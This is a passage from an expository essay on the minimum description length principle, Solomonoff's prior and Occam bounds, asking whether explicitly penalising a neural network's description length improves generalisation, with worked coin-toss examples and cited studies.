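# Whether rewarding compression explicitly helps or harms the learning of general, reliable models

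## What it means to reward a model for compression

To compress a dataset is to write it in fewer bits than a plain listing takes, while still letting a receiver recover it exactly. The number of bits used is called the description length, or code length. Compression matters to learning theory because a dataset can only be compressed if it contains some regularity, and a learner that has found the regularity can use it to predict what comes next. Ray Solomonoff built a theory of induction on this link in 1964. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned it into a practical statistical method, the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which selects the model that minimises the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. Neural network training usually minimises only the bits for the data and leaves out the bits for the model. Researchers disagree on whether including the bits for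 the model would make networks generalise better, change little, or do harm.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree in advance on the probability of every event. An event with probability $p$ then takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to report. The result of a fair coin toss takes one bit, an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten, and a certain event takes none.

A record of 1,000 coin tosses, 900 of them heads, takes 1,000 bits in a plain code that uses one bit per toss. If the sender and receiver both know that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, they can use a code that takes about 0.152 bits per head and 3.32 bits per tail, or about 469 bits in total.

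A sender can't transmit 0.152 of a bit, but arithmetic coding achieves the same effect over a long message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the procedure. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces proportional to the probabilities of the possible first symbols, keeps the piece for the symbol that occurred, and divides that piece in the same way for the next symbol. The width of the last piece equals the probability of the whole sequence. Specifying a number inside it takes about $-\log_2$ of that width in bits, and rounding adds a bit or so for the entire message.

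No code can make everything cheap. A receiver must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Any code with that property obeys the Kraft inequality,

$$\sum_z 2^{-L(z)} \le 1,$$

where $L(z)$ is the length of the codeword for message $z$. In words: all codewords share a budget of one, a codeword of length $L$ uses up $2^{-L}$ of it, and short codewords for some messages force long ones on the rest. The code that writes a, b and c as 0, 10 and 11 spends ½ + ¼ + ¼, which is the whole budget. The quantities $2^{-L(z)}$ behave just like probabilities, and the correspondence runs both ways: every probability distribution yields a code, and every code yields a distribution (possibly one that sums to less than one). Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, labels this the tutorial's most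 important observation. One consequence is that random data resist every code. If the coin is fair, the chance that a code fixed beforehand saves more than 20 bits on the sequence is below one in a million.

A neural classifier or language model outputs probabilities, and training lowers its cross-entropy loss, the sum of $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the training examples, where $y_i$ is the correct answer for input $x_i$. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that this sum is exactly a code length when the logarithms are in base 2. Delétang and colleagues conclude that language models already train on a maximum-compression objective. The trained models compress text well. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, ran 80 language models on text collected in July 2026. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4-31B compressed it to 6.0% of its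 original size on average, and a model with half a billion parameters compressed it to 9.9%.

### Paying for the model

These percentages assume that the receiver already has the model. Tan and colleagues don't count the storage of the parameters, which is reasonable for comparing predictions, but Rissanen's principle requires including it. Delétang and colleagues calculated compression both with and without the parameters. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its size. Including the parameters at two bytes each raised the figure to 1,408.9%, because the weights add 14 gigabytes to the one gigabyte of text being compressed. The ordinary file compressor gzip achieved 32.3% on either count because the program is a few kilobytes at most. The model's own length matters less when there is more data to compress. For 14 terabytes of text, the same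 weights would add a tenth of a percentage point.

The simplest code that includes the model is the two-part code. The sender first states a hypothesis $H$, then states the data $D$ with its help, for a total of

$$|H| + |D{:}H|$$

bits. In the coin example the hypothesis is the bias. Stating it to many decimal places would be a waste, since $n$ tosses only pin the bias down to within something like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A grid of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, values is fine enough, and picking one of 32 values takes 5 bits. The total is then about 474 bits. More generally, Grünwald gives a cost of about $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for a model with $k$ adjustable parameters.

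Without $|H|$, a hypothesis can reach the lowest possible loss just by listing the data. A hypothesis that states the exact result of every toss gives the observed sequence probability one, so $|D{:}H|$ is zero. But writing out that list in plain form takes 1,000 bits, so the two-part total is no shorter than the data itself.

Ordinary training minimises $|D{:}H|$ alone. So it already rewards compression of the data, and the dispute is over whether to charge for the model as well. An explicit model charge is a term in the training objective that penalises the description length of the model itself. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) has a recent example, for a type of network that learns a small function on each connection:

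$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\text{error}) + \beta\,\frac{k\log n}{2n}.$$

Here $k$ is a weighted count of the terms that the network is expected to keep switched on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly they are penalised. At $\beta = 1$ the second term is the $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$ of the coin example, divided by the number of data points, $n$. The paper describes this as a regulariser (anything added to training to limit overfitting) motivated by MDL, not as a complete code. Most penalties used in practice are approximations of this sort, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights, is an even looser approximation.

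A harder problem with $|H|$ is that it depends on the code for hypotheses. If the two parties had agreed beforehand on just nine possible coins, with biases from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, naming the right one would have taken 3.2 bits instead of 5. If they had agreed to send the bias as a standard 32-bit number, it would have taken 32. The difference hardly matters for one parameter, but Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to list the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in terms of probability in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. A code for weights amounts to a prior distribution $\alpha$ over them, and a setting $h$ takes $-\log_2 \alpha(h)$ bits, so the choice of $\alpha$ determines which networks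 count as simple. A penalty on a network's length is therefore not fully specified until someone fixes the code.

### Codes that avoid stating exact weights

In the prequential code, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and training procedure. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained model, both train their copies on that item, the sender encodes the second item with the updated model, and so on. Since the receiver can repeat every training step, it ends up with the trained model as well as the data, even though the sender never transmits the model.

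Laplace's rule is a suitable procedure for the coin. After $h$ heads in $t$ tosses, it predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(t+2)$. The first toss takes one bit to encode. If it was heads, a second head takes 0.585 bits, and the number of bits per head settles towards 0.152 as evidence builds up. Without the added 1 and 2, the rule would give tails a probability of zero after two heads, and the first tail would then take infinitely many bits. Laplace's rule encodes all 1,000 tosses in about 474 bits, whatever order the heads and tails came in.

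The prequential regret is the difference between this total and the code length of the same data under the final trained model,

$$R = L_{\text{preq}}(D) - L(D \mid \text{final model}),$$

which is about 5.4 bits here. These are the bits lost to poor predictions while the learner was still finding out the bias, and they come close to the 5 bits that the two-part code spent on stating it. For a neural network the regret has a picture: plot the loss on each new item as training data accumulate, and, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it, the final model's description length is the area between that curve and the level at which it flattens out.

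The regret measures the model's length only indirectly, because every bit in the message encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, under the distribution over weights that the training algorithm induces. The expected regret is therefore an upper bound on that description length. An inefficient learner can accumulate a large regret before reaching a simple model, so the regret depends on the training procedure as well as the final model.

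The variational code does send weights, but only as precisely as they need to be. The sender describes a distribution $\beta$ over weights in place of a single setting, and the cost is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[-\log_2 p(D\mid\theta)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $\beta$ has moved from the prior $\alpha$ that the two parties agreed on. Weights that can vary widely without hurting the predictions keep a broad distribution and take few bits to describe. The bits-back argument explains why the divergence is the right number of bits to count. The sender uses bits of another message, which the receiver also wants, to draw one exact setting $\theta$ from $\beta$. Stating $\theta$ takes $-\log_2\alpha(\theta)$ bits. The receiver uses $\theta$ to decode the data, reruns the sender's fitting procedure to work out $\beta$,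 and can then tell which bits determined the draw. This recovers $-\log_2\beta(\theta)$ bits of the other message. Subtracting them from the bits used to state $\theta$, and averaging over draws from $\beta$, gives the divergence.

For the coin, the variational code is as long as the prequential one. With a uniform prior and the best possible $\beta$, it uses about 4.7 bits for the bias and 469.7 for the tosses, the same total as Laplace's rule. For networks, the two codes differ in length because nobody can compute the best $\beta$, so researchers use a simple family such as independent Gaussians. Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the CIFAR-10 labels, which take 166,000 bits to list without compression. The best variational code they found took 89,000 bits, including the model, and the best prequential code took 45,300. A conventional network stored as 32-bit numbers took more than 428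 million bits. These figures come from different networks, but most of the gap is due to the coding.

### The shortest program

All the coin codes so far treat the tosses as independent. Suppose instead that every tenth toss is tails, without exception. There are still 900 heads, and the two-part, prequential and variational codes still take about 474 bits, since a coin with a bias is the only thing they can express. A one-line program does far better:

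`print("HHHHHHHHHT"*100)`

The program is 23 characters long, or 184 bits at eight bits per character. For a sequence ten times as long, the program grows by one character, while the biased-coin code grows to about 4,700 bits. The best compression depends on which models the parties allow.

Kolmogorov complexity allows every program as a description. It is the length of the shortest program that prints an object or computes a function. The Solomonoff prior weights programs by the same kind of length. This length depends on the reference machine, the computer or language in which it is measured. Under the invariance theorem, switching between two general-purpose languages changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence. Grünwald warns that when the dataset is small, this constant can still be large enough to make the choice of hypothesis depend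 on details of syntax. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a network could only be trained on a stand-in for it.

Allowing all programs as models does not always help, either. About $2^{464}$ sequences of 1,000 tosses have exactly 900 heads, but fewer than $2^{444}$ programs are shorter than 444 bits, so those programs can produce fewer than one in a million of the sequences. If the tosses really came from a biased coin, the biased-coin model almost certainly compresses them nearly as well as any program could.

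### What to compress, and what it should buy

A reward for short descriptions can apply to a network's weights, its internal representations or its behaviour. The codes above that count parameters towards the description length apply to the weights. Internal representations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output, and information bottleneck methods penalise how much information they retain about the input. Behaviour is the function from inputs to outputs, however the network computes it. Its natural measure is the length of the shortest program for that function, and Shaw and colleagues start from this measure.

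Compressing a model's weights, behaviour or representations need not compress the other two. Once the architecture is fixed, a short code for the weights gives a short program for the behaviour, because the program can unpack the weights and run the network. But simple behaviour doesn't guarantee a short code for the weights, since a network with a billion patternless weights can compute something as simple as "heads, with probability 0.9". Yang and colleagues also cite a construction in which the part of the network that produces the representations has memorised the training answers, yet looks compressed by the classical measure, which ignores how that part came to depend on the data.

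The reward should produce a general, reliable model. A general model has low error on new data from the same source as its training data. It also has low error on data unlike its training data, such as strings longer than any it trained on. This is called out-of-distribution generalisation, and success on similar data doesn't guarantee it. A reliable model also does not adopt false rules, which are patterns that held in the sample by accident.

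The coin example shows how penalizing model length can guard against false rules but delay the learning of true ones. Suppose the learner has seen only 20 tosses, with tails at the tenth and the twentieth. The rule "every tenth toss is tails" would save about 9 bits over a coin with bias 0.9, but stating it as a program like the one above takes more than 160, so a learner penalized for model length rejects it. That is the right decision if the tails fell there by chance. But if some mechanism is producing them, the learner keeps making needlessly vague predictions until the rule saves more bits than it takes to state, which in this language happens after roughly 370 tosses. With a terser language, the learner would adopt the rule sooner, but it would also be more likely to adopt a rule that fits only by coincidence.

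There are three competing views on rewarding compression explicitly. Advocates argue that networks need the reward because prediction loss alone does not favour a short exact rule over a sprawling approximation that fits the training data equally well. Others argue that the architecture and optimiser already favour short descriptions in ordinary training, so an explicit reward adds little. Critics argue that the reward is misleading or harmful, since the shortest description under a workable code may rely on a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change.

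## What Solomonoff's prior and Occam bounds guarantee

Most theoretical arguments for short descriptions rest on two results. Solomonoff's theorem covers an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. On data that a computer could have generated, this predictor's total error stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program for the source of the data. The Occam bound covers an ordinary learner with a finite sample. A short rule that fits the sample probably has a low error rate on new examples from the same source. Neither result covers training objectives, so how far they support explicitly penalizing a model's length depends on what their proofs require.

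### The Solomonoff prior

Toss a fair coin for every bit of a program, and run the result on a universal computer that reads its input bit by bit and prints as it goes. Nearly all such programs print nothing useful, but a few will happen to print something that begins with a given string $x$. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability of that happening:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

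Here $U$ is the reference machine, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that the tosses produce the program $p$. The sum includes a program only if no shorter beginning of it prints $x$, which avoids counting the same tosses twice.

In the earlier example of 1,000 coin tosses with tails at every tenth, the one-line program of 184 bits adds $2^{-184}$ to the sum, and a program that just lists the tosses adds about $2^{-1000}$. Both stay in the sum, but the short one has about $2^{816}$ times the weight.

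The probability that the symbol $a$ comes after $x$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$. Every program that has printed $x$ contributes to this prediction, and shorter programs have more weight. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to slightly less than one. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* rescales them to sum to one.

### Why the prior predicts well

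Suppose the data come from a distribution $\mu$ whose probabilities some program can calculate, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. This assumption covers many kinds of data, including sequences that are partly random. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) gives the example of a sequence that alternates digits of π with random digits. The probability that Solomonoff's prior $M$ assigns to the digit that comes next approaches 1 for the digits of π and 1/10 for the random ones.

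The derivation takes four steps, here for sequences of 0s and 1s.

1. *Dominance.* For every string $x$, $M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$. With probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the coin tosses begin with the shortest program for $\mu$. That program can use the remaining tosses to draw a sample from $\mu$, and the sample begins with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. These inputs alone contribute the right-hand side. (Hutter's version has an extra constant factor that depends on the machine, omitted below.)

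2. *Code length.* Taking logarithms gives $-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$. A code based on $M$ therefore needs at most $K(\mu)$ bits more than a code based on the true distribution, whether $x$ has a thousand symbols or a billion.

3. *One prediction at a time.* The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the excess bits are a sum over predictions. The expected excess at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prediction and $M$'s. All these divergences together come to at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural units.

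4. *Squared error.* If the true probability of a 1 is $y$ and the prediction is $z$, the divergence in natural units is at least $2(y-z)^2$. Hence

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t}))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$.

If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the expected total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most 34.7. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such predictions is below 3,500.

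The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so the predictor could do well for a million steps and then make a burst of errors. Vitányi and Li take the theorem to mean that the expected squared error falls faster than $1/n$. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that this does not follow, because the squared errors need not shrink steadily.

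For a sequence with no randomness the guarantee is easier to picture. The true distribution gives the sequence probability one, so by the second step $M$ spends at most $K$ bits on the whole of it. Let the predictor always guess the symbol it considers more probable. Each wrong guess means that the true symbol had a probability of ½ or less, which takes at least one bit to encode, so there can be at most $K$ wrong guesses. The endless version of the periodic coin sequence has this program:

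`while 1:print(end="HHHHHHHHHT")`

The program is 32 characters long, including the line break that marks its end, or 256 bits. On a machine that reads this language, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most 256 mistakes in total on the sequence.

### The Occam bound

The finite-sample result needs no universal computer. It needs a code for rules, fixed before anyone looks at the data, in which the rule $h$ has length $|h|$. Draw $n$ examples independently from one source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule that gets all $n$ of them right has an error rate on new examples from that source of at most

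$$\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof. A rule with error rate $p$ gets $n$ independent examples right with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. Call a rule bad if its error rate exceeds the bound above. Substituting that bound for $p$ shows that a bad rule fits the whole sample with probability at most $\delta\,2^{-|h|}$. The chance that at least one bad rule fits is at most the sum of these limits over all rules. By the Kraft inequality, the terms $2^{-|h|}$ sum to at most one, so the total is at most $\delta$.

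For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is 693 + 4.6 and the bound on the error rate is about 0.7%. For a rule of a million bits, the bound is 693%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. On yes-or-no questions, the bound is below the 50% error rate of random guessing only for rules shorter than about 72,000 bits, which is less than the 100,000 bits needed to list the answers. A network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each would need 2.2 billion examples to bring the bound down to 1%.

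If the rule makes some mistakes on the sample, the guarantee is weaker. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the version

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

with $|h|$ measured by Kolmogorov complexity. For the 1,000-bit rule the square root comes to 5.9 percentage points. This formula contains something like an MDL trade-off, since a longer rule can earn its extra bits by making fewer training errors.

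The bound holds however the learner found the rule. If ordinary training produces a network that can later be compressed to 1,000 bits, using a code chosen in advance, the 0.7% bound applies to it just as it would to a network trained with an explicit penalty on length. The bound therefore supports having a short rule, but it supports penalizing length only if training would otherwise produce a longer one.

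The proof relies on short rules being few, not on their being simple in the everyday sense. At most $2^{1000}$ rules can have codewords of 1,000 bits or fewer, which limits how many bad rules could fit the data by luck. Any other list of $2^{1000}$ rules would work as well, however convoluted the rules, as long as the list was written before seeing the data.

The bound also makes a short rule sufficient for good generalisation, but not necessary. If the truth takes a million bits to state, the correct rule has an error rate of zero, but the bound on its error is still 693%. A network's failure to compress therefore doesn't show that it generalises badly, only that this bound doesn't guarantee it generalises well.

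### Averaging over explanations or choosing one

Solomonoff's predictor keeps every explanation that fits the data, while MDL keeps only the one with the shortest total description. Vitányi and Li show with an example that this can change the prediction. A coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and the evidence makes 1/3 twice as probable as 2/3. The best single hypothesis is 1/3, but the best prediction for the next toss is the weighted average, which gives heads a probability of $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac49$.

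In most cases, MDL's predictions differ little from the weighted average's. Vitányi and Li prove that for typical sequences the shortest program has enough of the weight to be used alone for prediction. The rule "every tenth toss is tails" shows why. Its weight overtakes the biased coin's after roughly 370 tosses, and every further ten tosses multiply its relative weight by about 26. Ten tosses before the crossing, the rule has 4% of their combined weight, and ten tosses after, it has 96%. MDL switches to the rule at a single toss, while the average shifts to it over about twenty.

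In the worst case, a learner that picks a single shortest rule can make far more mistakes than one that averages over rules. Suppose there are 1,024 rules, each with a ten-bit code. One predicts tails on every toss, and each of the others predicts tails on every toss except toss $i$, with $i$ running from 1 to 1,023. The coin always lands tails. A learner that picks one of the shortest rules that fit, and breaks ties unluckily, starts with the rule that predicts heads on toss 1. When that fails, it switches to the rule that predicts heads on toss 2, and so on, making 1,023 mistakes in a row. A learner that averages over the surviving rules makes at most one mistake, because only one of them predicts heads on any given toss. In general, each mistake by the averaging learner removes at least half of the remaining weight, so it makes at most ten mistakes if the true rule has a ten-bit code,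 whereas a mistake by the selecting learner may remove only one rule.

Poland and Hutter prove a version of this for probabilistic predictions. If the true distribution is among the candidates, MDL's predictions do converge to the true ones. But the bound on the total error is exponentially worse than Solomonoff's, and they show that it can't be improved in general, even when all the candidates are coins with fixed biases. For a truth of 20 bits, the bound for averaging is about 7, while the bound for selecting is on the order of $2^{20}$, or a million. (If no candidate is correct, neither guarantee holds in general.)

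This matters for neural networks because training produces a single network. Poland and Hutter describe fitting a network with a suitable regulariser as a search for an MDL hypothesis. An explicit penalty on model complexity therefore comes with MDL's guarantee, not Solomonoff's. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* concludes that, in practice, MDL users must choose the candidates and their code lengths carefully. Averaging over all candidates is less sensitive to a poor choice but takes more computation.

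### No program can match the prior

Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable distribution, and no computable predictor has a guarantee that broad. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives probability ½ or less, based on the symbols so far. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and choosing each symbol in this way. But the predictor never learns the sequence, and loses at least one bit on every symbol.

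Putnam's construction does not apply to the Solomonoff prior because no program computes it. A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more candidate programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and the estimate of that ratio can rise or fall as the calculation continues, so nobody can tell how close it is to the true value. To get an actual prediction, someone must stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's construction applies to it.

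This failure may be harmless in practice, since nobody expects natural data to be generated by running a language model and choosing the opposite of its predictions. But it weakens the argument for treating Solomonoff's prior as an ideal, because the prior's distinguishing feature was universal reliability, which every computable approximation loses completely. Sterkenburg adds that "approximates Solomonoff induction" is an empty description, because for any computable predictor, someone could pick a universal machine and a limit on running time that make it count as an approximation.

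### Which machine counts the bits

The guarantee also depends on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes $K(\mu)$ by at most $c$, the number of bits needed to translate between them, and so changes the bound on squared error by at most $0.35c$. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the standard practice is to treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, because the theorems hold for every universal machine.

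But $c$ can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a universal machine on which every program is longer than $m$ bits. On that machine, Solomonoff's theorem can't guarantee fewer than $m$ mistakes in the first $m$ predictions, a bound that every predictor meets. If $m$ is a trillion, the predictor still converges eventually, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its performance on any dataset that people will collect.

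Even a small $c$ can matter. The error bound changes by an amount proportional to $c$, but the weight of an individual hypothesis can change by a factor of up to $4^c$, or about a million when $c$ is ten bits, according to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026). The paper considers a predictor that has learned one machine's prior and is tested on sequences from another's. The guarantee keeps its form, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the translation between the machines.

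A bad choice of universal machine can permanently harm a system that acts as well as predicts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions using a Solomonoff-style prior over environments. They construct a prior that puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The agent never deviates, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem, because it receives the next symbol whatever it predicted.

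Several remedies only move the choice somewhere else:

- Requiring the chosen machine to have short translations to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine is standard, as Leike and Hutter note. They also report a failed attempt by Markus Müller to single out natural machines by how easily the machines simulate one another.
- *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) places a prior over machines as well as programs. If it includes all universal machines, the result is the same class of priors as before, so the choice of machine returns as a choice of weights over machines.
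- *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine, an obvious choice to converge on, and treat their preferred languages as interpreters written for it. This keeps the constants small by convention.

How much the choice matters depends on the amount of data. With a million examples, a 1,000-bit difference in program length between two programming languages changes the Occam bound by 0.07 percentage points, which rarely matters. Codes for neural networks differ by far more. The longest of Blier and Ollivier's codes for the CIFAR-10 labels was over 9,000 times as long as the shortest, a gap too large for any realistic dataset to make negligible.

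Sterkenburg argues more broadly that the theory gives less support to Occam's razor than it seems to. The same family of priors can also be defined as averages over hypotheses with a wide range of weights, or by replacing the fair coin with a different source of random input. Program length need not play any special role in these definitions. The predictions are reliable because of dominance, the first step of the derivation, which only requires that every hypothesis has some weight. And since every distribution corresponds to a code, any computable predictor favours short descriptions under some code. "Prefer the simpler hypothesis" therefore gives no guidance until someone specifies which code to use and why it suits the data.

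This seems right about the theorems, but an explicit penalty based on a particular code may still work very well on the data people care about. Evidence for that would have to come from experiments with the code, because the universal theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another.

### Test data from another source

The Occam bound assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. The first step of the proof uses this assumption to calculate a rule's chance of fitting the sample from its error rate on new data. If the test data come from a different source, the rule's fit to the sample tells us nothing about its error rate on them.

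Yang, Li and colleagues show how the shortest rule can be the wrong one. Suppose a learner must recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training set is every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 are positive. A rule that lists these two strings fits the data perfectly and may well be shorter than a rule that compares the two counts. If so, an MDL learner picks the list, which rejects 000111 and every longer positive string.

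The paper's main case is multi-step reasoning. An ordinary chain-of-thought model writes all its intermediate steps into one long text and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, receives only that subproblem, and passes back the answer. Suppose the chain-of-thought learner finds a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. The paper proves that this rule answers at least one training subproblem incorrectly when that subproblem appears on its own. If it answered them all correctly, it would itself be a fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than every such rule.

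Six-layer transformers, one using chain of thought and one recursive, evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 10. Both were almost perfect on traces no longer than those in training. On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, accuracy was 24.5% for the chain-of-thought model and 99.3% for the recursive model. Beyond five times the limit, it was 9.7% and 76.4%. Both models were also tested with a shortcut in the training data, where a value returned deep in the computation always equalled the final answer. When the test data broke this link, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model, which couldn't see the value, scored 87.3%. These comparisons varied what the models could read rather than how training treated length, so they don't show whether an explicit length penalty would have made the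 models more or less likely to learn the shortcut.

Restricting what the model reads amounts to changing the code, because rules that use anything outside the current subproblem now have infinite length. The shortest rule that fits is then correct on every subproblem from training, whatever larger problem contains it, but it has no guarantee on new subproblems. So outside the training domain, a preference for short rules helps when the code makes the intended rule shorter than the shortcuts, and hurts when it doesn't.

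Solomonoff's theorem still applies when conditions change partway through a sequence, provided that a program can compute the distribution $\mu$ over the whole sequence. But the theorem limits only the total error, so the errors can cluster just after the change, when a reliable model would be most useful.

### The no-free-lunch objection

The *no free lunch* theorems seem to rule out any general argument for preferring short descriptions. The best known, proved by David Wolpert in 1996, shows that every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs with two classes. This is because, if all labellings are equally probable, each unseen label is an independent coin toss, and the training labels carry no information about it. A learner that prefers short rules then does no better than one that prefers long ones.

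The usual reply is to reject the uniform average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces it with a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity, which gives simple labellings more weight. This restores the advantage of short rules, but only by assuming that simple labellings are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues try to support that assumption with evidence about real data.

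They first point out that random data hardly ever compress, so a uniform average over problems is almost entirely an average over incompressible ones. They then prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which makes the connection to compression explicit. With high probability, describing a classifier for random labels takes about as many bits as the classifier saves in describing those labels, or more. A model of limited size therefore can't do appreciably better than guessing on a large dataset with random labels.

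Real labels, unlike uniformly random ones, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular datasets, and used them to compress the labels. Even counting the compressed weights, the architecture and the decompression program, the result was much shorter than a plain list of the labels for both image sets and most of the tables. This rules out uniformly random labels in those datasets with extremely high confidence. They conclude that real problems share enough structure for one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity to handle many of them.

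That is a good answer to Wolpert's theorem, which averages over problems that mostly don't resemble the ones people want to solve, but it doesn't make the preference for short descriptions universal. Goldblum and colleagues measured compressibility with particular networks and a particular code, so they showed that this code suits these datasets. Expecting it to suit the next dataset is itself an inductive step. They also distinguish the no-free-lunch question from the problem of models failing on test data unlike their training data. Compressible labels don't prevent that failure.

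Sterkenburg agrees with Goldblum and colleagues that a learner succeeds when its bias matches the data. Goldblum and colleagues think that one broad bias, which Kolmogorov complexity describes well, matches most of the data that matter. Sterkenburg thinks this is a particular bias that happens to work, and that it needs its own explanation, including an account of the data on which it would fail.

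## The case for charging a network for its own length

Several of the main advocates of an explicit penalty on model length are linguists, for whom choosing between rules that fit the same sentences is an old problem. *Minimum Description Length Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) traces this problem to Noam Chomsky, who argued in 1965 that a theory of language learning needs an "evaluation measure" to justify selecting one grammar over another. In a neural network, the training objective plays this role by ranking the possible settings of the weights. Matan Abudy, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir argue that the usual objectives rank them wrongly, and that a better optimiser can't fix this.

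The standard example for this argument is the language $a^nb^n$, strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM, a common type of network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, can count, so some setting of its weights handles strings of any length. But trained LSTMs usually learn an approximation that fails on long strings. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) attributes this failure to the training objective rather than to too little data or too few training steps.

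### Why fit alone rewards memorising

Any finite sample contains patterns that are due to chance. Lan and colleagues generate their strings by adding another a–b pair with probability 0.7 and stopping with probability 0.3. The longest string in a sample of 1,000 had 21 a's, but the generator produces a longer one about once in 2,600 strings.

Two hypotheses about this sample are the true rule, which has a single number, 0.3, and a table of how often each length occurred. The table fits better, by about 15 bits on a typical sample of this size, because it also matches the sample's chance variation. But it assigns zero probability to every string with more than 21 a's. A learner that minimises only prediction loss still picks the table. More data would make the table's mistakes rarer, but the table would still fit any finite sample at least as well as the rule.

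Counting the model's bits reverses the ranking. At the earlier rate of $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits per adjustable number, the table takes about 105 bits to state and the rule about 5, so the rule wins by some 85 bits overall. (Minimising the model's bits alone would be no better than minimising the data's, since the shortest network ignores the data.)

In practice, people guard against memorising by holding back some data and using it to choose the penalty, the network size and when to stop training. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) object in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* that this is trial and error after the fact, whereas a minimum description length (MDL) score can select the model from the training data alone. They concede that MDL can still overfit if the sample happens to be unrepresentative enough.

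### Why small weights are not simple weights

The most common penalties limit the size of the weights. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and the L2 penalty, a close relative of weight decay, adds up their squares. The linguists object that a weight's size doesn't measure how much information it holds. Abudy's extreme case is a network that stores *War and Peace* in a single weight by encoding the book as a string of bits and putting them after the point, as in 0.1011…. However long the book is, the weight stays below 1, so both penalties are smaller than for a weight of exactly 1.

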